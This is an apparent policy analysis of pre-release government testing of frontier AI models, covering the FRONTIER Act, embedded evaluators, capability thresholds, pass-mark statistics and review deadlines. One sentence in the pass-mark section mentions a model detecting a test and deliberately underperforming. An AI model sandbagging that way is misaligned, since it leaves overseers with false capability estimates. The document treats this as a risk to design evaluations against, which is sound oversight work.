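The FRONTIER Act would require a verification organisation to continually assess a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and protective measures, with a written report at least every six months. It would not require the organisation to test a model before its release. A developer could receive a good report in January, release a new model in February and not face the next regular report until July.

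Two clauses in the U.S. House of Representatives text come close to requiring an outside test. The first requires a large developer's published framework to explain how the developer uses a third party to assess whether its models will exceed its risk thresholds and whether its protections work. The developer must follow its framework, so some outside assessment has to take place, but the bill sets no deadline for it. The second requires a developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new model, including "the extent to which a third party was utilized". A smaller frontier developer, which doesn't need a framework, could apparently report that it used no third party and still release the model.

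Officials and evaluators could still arrange a test in time. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment when needed to monitor a significant change in risk. A verification organisation would have to report within seven days if new capabilities overturned an earlier favourable finding. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. The bill does not count access for evaluation as deployment, so developers could let evaluators try a model early without triggering the duties of deployment.

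The assessments would also cover models that a developer uses only internally, which addresses METR's main criticism of pre-release testing. The executive order provides an early look at a model before partners get it, but no continuing oversight. Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring the verification organisation to report on each major new model before deployment.

### Evaluators inside the companies

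Anthropic and OpenAI have made their own arrangements. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

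In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users and developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

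Embedded evaluators can follow a model from its first internal use, so they don't have to learn a company's systems from scratch when a review period starts. The new terms also look better than those of METR's study in the spring, when any of the four companies could drop out silently. But OpenAI's right to redact could be wide, because much of what an embedded evaluator sees is confidential. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary review disputed redactions in verification organisations' reports, while a voluntary agreement has no such reviewer unless the parties appoint one.

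The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's authority. Examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. But METR has more freedom to disclose its findings, since bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential.

Private evaluators can have potential conflicts of interest too. METR now works inside two competing companies and has to keep each one's secrets from the other. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, is partly owned by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, which invested in it in 2025. That need not affect Goodfire's work, but a licensing authority would have to judge such links. The supply of qualified evaluators is another limit. If every developer needed six resident evaluators, five developers would need 30, and developers often want to hire the people qualified for this work.

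### Which government tests first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Anthropic appears to have complied, since it did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model.

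The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the US should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim about past policy seems inconsistent with what happened in June, when the US government and UK AISI were both attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

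On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about the report, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026).

There is a reasonable case for governments to test a model in sequence. If the model can find flaws in American government networks, the United States has good reason to fix those flaws before more people get access to the model. Fewer people handle an unreleased model at one time, and the second government can concentrate on questions that the first left open. The developer's staff also need to support only one team of testers at a time.

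The main drawback is delay. If the American review took 30 days and UK AISI wanted as long, a developer would have to wait 60 days before giving the model to partners. Most developers would not wait, so the second government would probably get a shorter test or none before release. That would also interrupt UK AISI's series of cyber results, which is one of the better ways to see how fast cyber capabilities are growing.

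Two teams testing in parallel take no longer than the slower team would alone, and each can check the other's results. If one team gets a model to complete an attack and the other does not, the second team probably did too little elicitation. A team that starts by reading another's report is more likely to look in the same places and miss the same things.

Parallel testing therefore seems the better default for close allies. The American concern about unrepaired systems could justify a head start of several days for the classified cyber tests, or an agreement that UK AISI reports serious flaws to the affected government first, but not holding back the whole model until the American review is over. The official's other reason, the nationality of the companies, would put Britain second whatever the model could do.

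## Setting the capability threshold that brings a model into review

No tester has the staff to examine every new model for a month, so a regime needs a rule for choosing the few worth examining. The rule can depend on the size of the model or its developer, on how the model ranks against others, or on the dangerous things it can do. Existing laws mostly use size, while the US framework of 2026 uses measured ability.

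### Size, rank and measured ability

The usual proxy for an AI model's danger is training compute, the total number of arithmetical operations used to train it. Compute is easy to count and tends to rise with the danger. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to perform that many. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, presumably because a small specialised model can be dangerous in its own field.

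American lawmakers have kept the higher number. The laws of California, New York and Illinois all use it, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and so does the FRONTIER Act. Several of these rules add a test of the developer's size:

| Rule | Training compute | Size of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act (a bill)** | More than 10²⁶ operations | "Large": revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months. "Very large": revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months |
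| **California's SB 53** | More than 10²⁶ operations | "Large": revenue above $500 million a year |
| **EU AI Act** | More than 10²³ operations for general-purpose models, more than 10²⁵ for those classed as posing systemic risk | None |

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the Californian figures, and the U.S. House of Representatives text gives the federal ones. These figures determine which developers must publish a safety framework, assess their models or hire an outside evaluator. None of the figures automatically triggers government testing of a model.

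Compute has advantages as a trigger. A developer knows the figure before training starts, and two people who count it honestly will get roughly the same answer. The FRONTIER Act also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

Compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model gains much of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The bill's definition has no clause that adds the larger model's compute to the small model's total.

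Revenue is a worse guide to danger, though it is a fair indication of which developers can afford an auditor. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as "large" only if it meets both a revenue and a spending threshold, so a start-up that had spent $10 billion on training but sold nothing would not have to publish a safety framework, whatever its model could do.

A Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposal would regulate large frontier developers rather than particular models, on the grounds that the main task for now is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. That makes sense for continuing oversight, which has to include models that a company uses only internally. It doesn't help much with choosing which models to test before release, since a large developer may release many models a year and most of them will be unremarkable.

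A relative trigger depends on how a model compares with those already available. The Center for American Progress defines frontier models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced models, and calls this a moving benchmark. The EU uses a similar test alongside its compute threshold. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the European Commission has wide discretion to decide which capabilities match "the most advanced models", a standard left broad because it is expected to evolve.

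A relative trigger never needs updating, and it concentrates effort on models that can do something new. Its weakness is that a model can be dangerous without being the most capable. If three companies each have a model that can break into a hospital's network, the third-best model endangers the hospital as much as the best one does.

The most direct trigger for review is a model's measured capability. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a government benchmark for dangerous ability is a better basis for review than Biden's order was. This is right in principle, but someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing, and a review regime has to resolve that circularity.

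### From a cheap count to a full review

The usual way to break it is to go in steps, from a cheap check on many models to an expensive one on a few:

1. **Count.** The developer reports any training run that will pass a compute figure. This costs almost nothing and gives testers weeks of notice.
2. **Screen.** Testers run a short, mostly automated set of tasks for each kind of danger. It takes days.
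3. **Review.** Models that score above the pass mark in any area get the full review period, with specialists and serious elicitation.

The early steps should include too many models rather than too few. A model flagged unnecessarily at the first step goes through only a few days of screening, but a model below the compute threshold is never screened. This is a reason to use the European threshold of 10²⁵ training operations rather than the American 10²⁶ for the first step, even if 10²⁶ is a sensible threshold for heavier duties.

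Officials also need a way to review a model that falls below the compute threshold, such as a distilled model with surprising results. The European Commission can similarly designate a model below its threshold as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it.

The White House order includes a benchmark but leaves each developer to decide when to ask whether a model is covered. A developer that underestimates its model may never ask. Even in a voluntary system, a compute threshold would usefully prompt developers to ask.

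### How to write a capability threshold

A usable threshold has five parts: the threat, the actor who would carry it out, a task that stands in for the threat, a baseline showing how well the actor would do without the model, and a pass mark. "Dangerous cyber capabilities" is too vague to be a threshold, because two testers could look at the same results and disagree about whether the model had them.

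Developers' own policies have some of these parts. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its "High" threshold for biology at a model that gives meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats. It defined novices as people with a basic technical background, and measured the help against the tools available in 2021. This provided a threat, an actor and a baseline, but the threshold itself included no task or pass mark. The "High" threshold for cyber covered a model that could automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or could automate finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. This loosely specified a task but no actor, and people could easily disagree about what counts as "reasonably" well-defended.

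Complete thresholds might look like the two below. The figure of 50 people comes from the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophic risk, and the 32 steps are those of UK AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones". The other numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Cyber | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat** | Criminals take over a company's whole network | Someone releases a known disease agent and kills or seriously injures more than 50 people |
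| **Actor** | A small gang with no expert in finding new flaws | A biology graduate with no experience of weapons work |
| **Task** | Complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network | Plan and correct laboratory work on a harmless substitute |
| **Baseline** | The same gang with ordinary hacking tools and no AI model | Similar graduates with internet access and no AI model |
| **Pass mark** | The model succeeds in 20% of attempts | Graduates with the model succeed twice as often as those without |

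Test tasks are always substitutes for the real threat, and they differ from it in ways that matter. "The Last Ones", for instance, has no active defenders, and a biologist who corrects a harmless procedure on paper has not shown that she could carry out the dangerous one in a lab. Testers can allow for these differences when they choose the pass mark, but they should record how they did so.

Choosing the baseline for measuring added capability is harder than it seems, as the June dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak showed. Anthropic said the jailbreak added almost nothing to what weaker AI models could do. It might have added a good deal compared with having no AI models, and nobody had agreed on which comparison to use.

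If the baseline includes other AI models, every release raises it. Each new model may add only a little to the one before, but these small increases can add up to one that nobody would have accepted all at once. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem, at least for information, because it disregards what a model reveals only if people could find much the same material from a source "other than a foundation model". OpenAI's fixed baseline date of 2021 had a similar effect. A fixed baseline becomes artificial over time, because blocking help that anyone can already get elsewhere protects nobody, but this is a minor drawback when the baseline is used to decide whether to review a model.

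### Where to put the pass mark

Suppose officials have 100 hacking tasks and decide that a model is dangerous if it can do 60% of tasks of this kind. This danger line applies to the model's true rate, which is the share it would solve if testers had an endless supply of similar tasks. The score on 100 tasks is only an estimate of that rate and can be higher or lower by chance.

A model with a true success rate of 60% scores an average of 60 on a 100-task test, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9 tasks. It scores below 60 about 46% of the time, so if officials set the pass mark at the danger line, they will miss nearly half of the models that are exactly on that line.

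They can lower the pass mark to 50, about two standard deviations below the line. A model with a true rate of 60% then escapes only about 2% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 50%, which is below the danger line, now goes to review about half the time. The table gives the chance that a model is sent to review under these two rules, and under a third rule that uses 400 tasks:

| True rate | 100 tasks, review at 60 or more | 100 tasks, review at 50 or more | 400 tasks, review at 220 (55%) or more |
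|---|---|---|---|
| **40%** | Almost 0% | 3% | Almost 0% |
| **50%** | 3% | 54% | 3% |
| **55%** | 18% | 87% | 52% |
| **60%** | 54% | 98% | 98% |

The best rule depends on how many models testers can handle and how bad a miss would be. Suppose 20 models come up for screening in a year, 18 with a true rate of 50% and two with a true rate of 60%. With a threshold of 60%, officials would carry out about one unnecessary review every two years and miss about one dangerous model a year. With a threshold of 50%, they would carry out nearly ten unnecessary reviews a year and miss about one dangerous model in 30 years. The lower threshold looks better for abilities that could kill people, but ten extra reviews a year would be too many for a small institute.

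Running four times as many tasks halves the effect of luck, so the pass mark can rise to 55% with no more misses, and the model with a true rate of 50% rarely goes to review. To avoid running all 400 tasks on every model, testers could start with 100, release any model that scores below 50%, and give the rest another 300 before deciding on a full review. This procedure would miss a model on the danger line less than 4% of the time.

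This arithmetic assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks are 20 groups of five near-copies, and a model that solves one copy solves all five, the test is no more precise than one with 20 tasks. The safety margin would then have to be about 22 points instead of 10. The calculation also ignores errors that shift every score in the same direction, such as weak elicitation or a model that detects the test and deliberately underperforms.

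Real tests are often much smaller than 100 tasks. The April version of Mythos Preview succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones", which is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. A model with a true rate of 60%, the May version's score, would succeed three times or fewer in about 5% of such tests, so the comparison is weak evidence of a large improvement. The May version's first successes on "Cooling Tower" make the improvement more believable. A regime that relied on ten attempts at one exercise would need a very low pass mark, perhaps a single success.

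### Allowing for improvement after the test

The 10-point margin allows for chance variation in test scores, but not for the possibility that users may later get more out of the model than the testers did. For example, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached UK AISI's token limit, so a user who let it use more tokens could expect better results.

In the example, suppose that such improvements usually add 8 points before anyone tests the model again. A model with a true rate of 52% today will then reach the danger line of 60% while it is in use. To catch that model 98% of the time, officials have to set the pass mark at 42%, 10 points below its true rate. They will then review a model with a true rate of 42% about half the time, even though it will probably never get past 50%.

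The 8-point margin should be based on evidence. Testers could rerun last year's models with this year's tools and record how far the scores rose. Without such data, the margin is a guess, and developers can fairly object to a large one. Testers could also retest more often, because a model retested every three months has less time to improve between tests than one retested yearly.

Dangerous abilities can also arise unexpectedly, which is why *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends safety margins. Past gains are a poor guide to such sudden jumps. A margin big enough for any conceivable jump would bring every model into review, so monitoring after release is also needed.

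### When a changed model counts as a new one

Developers alter their models constantly, so a testing regime has to decide which changes need a new test. The EU again uses a compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

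The rule spares the many firms that adapt a model for their own business, as the Commission wants, but it is poor at identifying dangerous changes. Removing a model's trained refusals takes a tiny share of the original compute, and connecting it to new hacking tools takes none. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, a modifier could use over 3 × 10²⁵, which is more than the EU's own threshold for systemic risk, without exceeding the rule's limit.

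The FRONTIER Act instead goes by the kind of change made to a model. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, and gives as examples a new fine-tuning option, a new feature and the release of the weights. The examples are sensible, but the definition is circular because a developer may need to do the assessment to learn whether it was necessary. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. After a substantial modification, the developer would have to publish a new report, but the bill wouldn't require a new outside test.

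A simpler approach for a pre-release regime is to have the developer rerun the short screen on every new set of weights and whenever it adds a major tool. A full review follows only if the score rises past the pass mark or by more than chance would explain. If only the safeguards change, testers need to repeat only the safeguard tests. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share their weights, would need one capability review and separate safeguard tests.

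The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook for complying with the AI Act, lets a developer skip the independent evaluation if it shows that a model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the Code's requirements, based on benchmark results and features such as the architecture. This is useful because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the information.

### Thresholds that age

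A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time. Developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, so dangerous models start to appear below the threshold. Chips also get cheaper, so more companies cross the threshold with models that are no longer unusually capable.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the compute and size thresholds at least every two years, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware, but could only raise them. If better algorithms made it possible to train a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to pass a new law to bring it into review. The sponsors may have wanted to stop an agency from expanding its own authority, which is a reasonable concern. Letting the Under Secretary lower the thresholds for a limited time, with Congress free to overrule the change, would address that concern and still allow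 such models to be reviewed.

California allows the threshold to be raised or lowered, but the process is slow. Goodwin reports that the state's Department of Technology advises the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions, and the legislature must then act for any change to take effect.

Capability thresholds also become outdated. At first no model could solve UK AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, but within a year models could solve most of them. Once most new models pass a test, it no longer distinguishes the ones that need attention, and officials have to choose between setting harder tasks and raising the pass mark. Harder tasks are usually better, provided that testers also run the old ones for a while to keep the results comparable.

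Officials may also have good reason to relax a threshold. If defenders have used a model to repair most of the flaws it can find, the next model with the same ability is less dangerous than the first. Relaxing the threshold should be an explicit decision based on evidence. A relative trigger relaxes it automatically whenever a stronger model comes out, whether or not anyone has repaired the flaws.

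### The exemption for open models

The order defines a covered model by its cyber ability alone, and the NSA director decides which models qualify. The unpublished framework is reportedly narrower. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers only frontier models that are closed-source (the developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define the last two terms. The first condition is in effect the exemption for open-weight models that Dahlkamp and colleagues reported. An open-weight model could therefore meet the order's cyber threshold and still not be covered by the framework.

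The exemption may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending review to open models.

Several arguments support leaving open models out. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models do not yet match the best American closed models. Many of the strongest open models come from China, and a voluntary American scheme has no power over Chinese companies. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two advanced Chinese models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

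The first argument supports a threshold rather than an exemption. If open models are less capable, they will fall below the threshold anyway, so an exemption would only affect those capable enough to be covered. The gap between open and closed models can also close quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes how new closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic pulled well ahead in 2025, and how an update to R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, soon brought it close to them again.

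The argument about China is stronger, but it doesn't apply to American developers of open models such as Nvidia, which could take part in review as easily as OpenAI does. They would fall somewhat behind if they had to wait for review while their Chinese competitors did not. Still, review before publication matters most for open weights, because publication ends the developer's control, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Users can remove the safeguards and keep improving the model for years, so the threshold for review should arguably be lower for open models than for closed ones.

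Axios also reports that, under one clause, nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release. This promise to people who build on published weights is sensible, and the government could keep it while still testing American open models before publication. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, has no exemption for open models and gives the release of weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment.

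A lower running cost should not exempt a model from review either, because it also makes large-scale misuse cheaper.

### Whether to publish the threshold

The main reason to publish the threshold is to make reviews predictable. Theresa Payton, a former chief information officer in George W. Bush's White House, told Mitchell that nobody had a great understanding of what would put a model "in the penalty box".

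As Stan notes, a developer that knows the terms in advance can build for them, while others have to guess. Publishing the threshold also lets outsiders notice mistakes in it.

The case for secrecy rests on security and the risk of gaming the tests. Stan considers security the strongest argument available to the administration, although officials had not made it publicly, because sophisticated adversaries could learn from a published framework what testers check and what they don't. Mitchell adds that defenders of the secrecy also point out that the document is still changing. This defence is weak, because governments routinely publish rules and amend them later.

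Gaming is a more serious problem, and a developer could do it without cheating on the test itself. In the earlier example, a model with a true rate of 55% has about a 13% chance of scoring below the pass mark of 50 on a single run. If the developer privately tests five slightly different versions, the chance that at least one scores below 50 is about half. The developer could then submit that version and honestly report its score.

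Knowing the threshold helps a developer avoid review only if it also has the test tasks. A company that knows the mark is 50 out of 100 but cannot see the questions gets little more than a rough idea of whether to expect a review, which is what honest developers need. Officials can prevent the remaining manipulation by using fresh tasks and counting every official run, not just the best one for the developer. In a voluntary system, a company determined to avoid review can do so more easily by not taking part.

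Officials should publish the threat, the actor, the type of task, the baseline and the score that triggers review, but keep the tasks themselves secret. They should also publish how often the rule will miss a model that is just dangerous enough to need review, and how often it will select a harmless one.

Some cyber thresholds could be an exception. If naming a task type would reveal a secret attack method, officials could describe the task in general terms and let a cleared outside panel check the details.

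### How developers' published thresholds compare

Developers have had more practice than governments at writing capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of a dozen companies and finds that they commonly set thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk and require new protections. A regime could save time by adopting the best of these thresholds.

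Few companies' frameworks are good enough to adopt as they stand. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would reach 54%.

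The results most relevant to thresholds were among the worst, with every company scoring below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, so an outsider could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors. This brings back the problem of the rising baseline, because all their standards can slip together if each company may do what the others have done. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation.

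These scores warrant some caution because SaferAI based its criteria on a framework it had helped develop, and a young industry was bound to look bad next to aviation. The study also graded documents rather than behaviour. A company with a vague policy may still test its models carefully. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, for example, contain far more precise measurements than its 2025 framework required. Several companies have also revised their policies since the study. But vagueness matters more when a policy serves as a legal standard. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues observe that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

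The EU's Code of Practice partly fixes this. Developers who sign it must set measurable, capability-based criteria for acceptable risk in advance and compare each model with them before release. But developers still choose the level of risk they accept, so a company could write a clear threshold and set it too high for any of its models to reach.

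## Setting the length of the review and what happens when time runs out

Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model before trusted partners get it. The White House text has no rule on when the period starts, whether it pauses if testers lose access, who may extend it, or what happens if testers haven't finished by day 30. The unpublished framework may fill some of these gaps. These details matter about as much as the number of days, because a 30-day period that starts before testers can log in may give them less time than a 14-day period that starts once everything works.

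### How 90 days became 30

The 30-day period came out of less than two weeks of bargaining. President Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May that gave the government up to 90 days. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked text. According to the lobbying firm BGR, the signed order differs from that draft in two notable ways: it shortens the period and adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

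The 90 days were meant to let agencies test models for dangerous capabilities, find vulnerabilities and prepare defences before hackers or foreign adversaries could exploit them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some AI companies in the talks wanted 14 days instead, as CNN reported and ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* repeated.

The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks had told the president that companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary process might later become mandatory. Trump told reporters that the order could get in the way of America's lead.

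The industry was not fully united. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that AI companies had called 90 days too burdensome for such a fast-moving industry. But executives at several of the largest firms also told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models kept getting more powerful. Aides reworked the text over a weekend, and Trump approved it on 1 June because he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

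None of these accounts mentions anyone working out how long the tests take. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut a minor win for the industry. He thought Sacks had lost the larger fight, since nearly everything else in the draft survived.

There are good arguments against 90 days, especially in a voluntary scheme. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the draft but conceded that a developer that takes part will release its model later than one that doesn't. Models also go out of date quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released its successor, Mythos 5, on 9 June. A 90-day review that began with the announcement would have ended on 6 July, almost four weeks after Mythos 5 came out.

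Delaying a release can also hurt customers. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by lawyers at the firm Fenwick, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, points out that if a developer's next model fixes a security flaw, a 30-day hold would leave companies with that flaw for another month. A review regime could avoid most of this harm by letting developers put urgent fixes into the old model without a new review.

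The argument about China is weaker than it sounds, because making every American model wait 30 days would set the industry back one month in total, not one month per model. Each model would come out a month later, but the interval between models would stay the same. This holds only if developers can keep working during the review, and the August framework may make that harder, since Mitchell reports that it would limit employees' access to the model under review. Developers use their newest models to help build the next ones, so a long review under those terms could slow them down.

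The strongest argument for a 90-day review is that defenders need time to repair the flaws the model finds, and large organisations often take months to install a fix. But the order has a separate stage for that, when trusted partners have the model and the public doesn't. If the review only has to establish what the model can do, and repairs continue during the partner stage, about 30 days is reasonable.

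### How much time testers have had

Developers and testers seldom publish how long a test took. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 two years earlier.

The record for 2026 is less complete. Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, so outside testers had at most six weeks, assuming they didn't get it before the staff did. Governments and private testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards for "weeks" before its release, but the start date hasn't been published. The 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6 doesn't show how long testers had, because it restricted access for customers rather than testers.

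Before the order, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Kevin Frazier had suggested that developers give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities "a few weeks" before release, according to the James Madison Institute. The testers who were given more time than others already seem to have been getting roughly that long.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to an official standard. As Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises, it generally requires developers of the riskiest models to bring in qualified independent evaluators and give them adequate access. Evaluators should also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the Code gives at least 20 working days as an example of sufficient time for most risks and methods.

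Thirty calendar days contain between 20 and 22 working days, so the American period just meets the European Code's figure if nothing goes wrong. Fourteen calendar days contain only ten working days. However, the Code's figure covers only the evaluation, and a review also needs time for setting up, hearing the developer's reply and writing a report.

### What starts the clock

The order counts back from the date a developer plans to give the model to partners. This is convenient for the developer but risky for the testers. If the planned date is 31 March and the developer promises access on 1 March, but the testers can't run the model properly until 9 March, they lose eight days through no fault of their own.

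It is safer to start the clock when the testers confirm that they have everything they need. Similarly, companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days, and the wait starts only once they have filed complete forms. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more cautious. It takes 60 days to decide whether an application is fit to review. For drugs with a new active ingredient, the main clock starts only after that and runs for ten months, or six for a priority drug.

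For an AI model, a complete submission would include at least:

- working access to the model at a speed that allows large tests
- a version without the usual safeguards, and the version that the developer intends to release
- the software tools that the model will have in use
- the developer's own test results, with enough detail to repeat them
- the release plan, including who gets the model first
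- the name of an engineer who can fix problems within a day.

Testers should have a short deadline for checking the list, perhaps three working days, after which the review period starts automatically. Otherwise they could delay a launch indefinitely by repeatedly reporting missing documents.

According to Mitchell, officials told companies at the August meeting to submit models as close to launch as possible. This was a change from July, when the discussions were still about earlier snapshots, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

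Testers should judge the near-final model. But if they have no access before then, they spend the first days of the review learning how to run it. A developer could give them an early snapshot to practice on a few weeks beforehand, and start the review period only when it submits the near-final model.

### What pauses or restarts it

A delay should count against whoever causes it. If the developer's servers fail, the review clock should stop until they work again. If the testers are short of staff, the clock should keep running, because otherwise the government could extend any review by under-funding the people who do it. The European Commission applies the first rule in merger reviews, where it can stop the clock when companies fail to supply information it has formally demanded.

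Changes to the model are harder to handle, because developers go on improving a model until the last moment and often for good reasons. A developer that fixes a weakness the testers have just found should not have to go back to day one. But if new weights never restarted the clock, a developer could submit a mediocre version and replace it on day 29. The short screen described earlier can tell the two cases apart. One possible set of rules is:

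| Event | Effect on the clock |
|---|---|
| **The developer fails to provide working access** | Pauses until access is back |
| **The testers' staff or computers are overloaded** | Keeps running |
| **The developer changes only the safeguards** | Keeps running, with up to five days added if the change comes in the last ten days |
| **New weights, with no real rise on the screen** | Pauses for the screen, then continues |
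| **New weights, with a clear rise on the screen** | Restarts |
| **The developer withdraws the model** | Ends, and a later submission starts a new review |

The screen could miss a new ability that none of its tasks covers, so testers should also be able to ask for a restart, whatever the scores, if the developer has added a large amount of training in a dangerous area.

### Who may extend it, and how often

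Some reviews will need more time for good reasons, such as a surprising result on day 25 that nobody has managed to repeat. A fixed limit with no exceptions would force testers either to publish a result they don't trust or to leave it out.

Both of the older systems allow extensions only for particular reasons. The FDA can add three months if the applicant submits major new material during the review. American merger officials can make a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. Because complying often takes months, the buyer sometimes withdraws its notice and refiles, which it can do once without paying a new fee. Refiling gives officials another 30 days and may avoid the second request.

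The company makes that manoeuvre by choice. An AI developer might likewise prefer ten more days of testing to a report with results marked as unfinished, so a regime should let the developer agree to more time whenever it likes.

One 15-day extension without the developer's consent seems enough. The head of the testing body should have to approve it in writing and name the test that needs more time. A heavy workload should not count as a reason. The review would then last at most 45 days, plus any pauses the developer caused, and a company could plan around that. If several governments test the same model in turn, each extension also delays the next tester, which is another reason to keep extensions rare.

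### What silence means

If the review period ends without a result, the developer may be free to release the model, the review may continue for a set time, or the model may have to remain unreleased. Who is harmed by slow testing depends on which of these rules applies.

Under the US framework, at least on paper, a developer can release its model if the review period ends without a government response. Hayes and colleagues note that the order gives the government no authority to delay or block a model. American mergers have the same default. Companies may complete a deal once the waiting period ends, though officials can still sue afterwards. In 2021, during a surge of filings, the FTC began writing to companies whose deals it had not finished examining, warning them that its investigation was still open and that they would be merging at their own risk.

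When the FDA misses a deadline for reviewing a drug, the drug stays unapproved. This protects patients from unexamined drugs, but it also lets an agency stop a product by doing nothing, without giving reasons that anyone can challenge. The same rule for AI models would come close to the compulsory preclearance that section 3 of the order disclaims.

### OpenAI's proposal for a deadline without a veto

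The most developed plan for a mandatory review that ends in release comes from a company that would have to undergo it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which the company dated 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, proposes that Congress require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. The requirement would begin only when CAISI had enough expertise and staff. It would work like this:

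1. CAISI tests the model's capabilities and its safeguards, and assesses the risk of the system as the public would get it.
2. It recommends changes but cannot approve or block the release.
3. The developer decides whether to release, and publishes the findings and its response to them.
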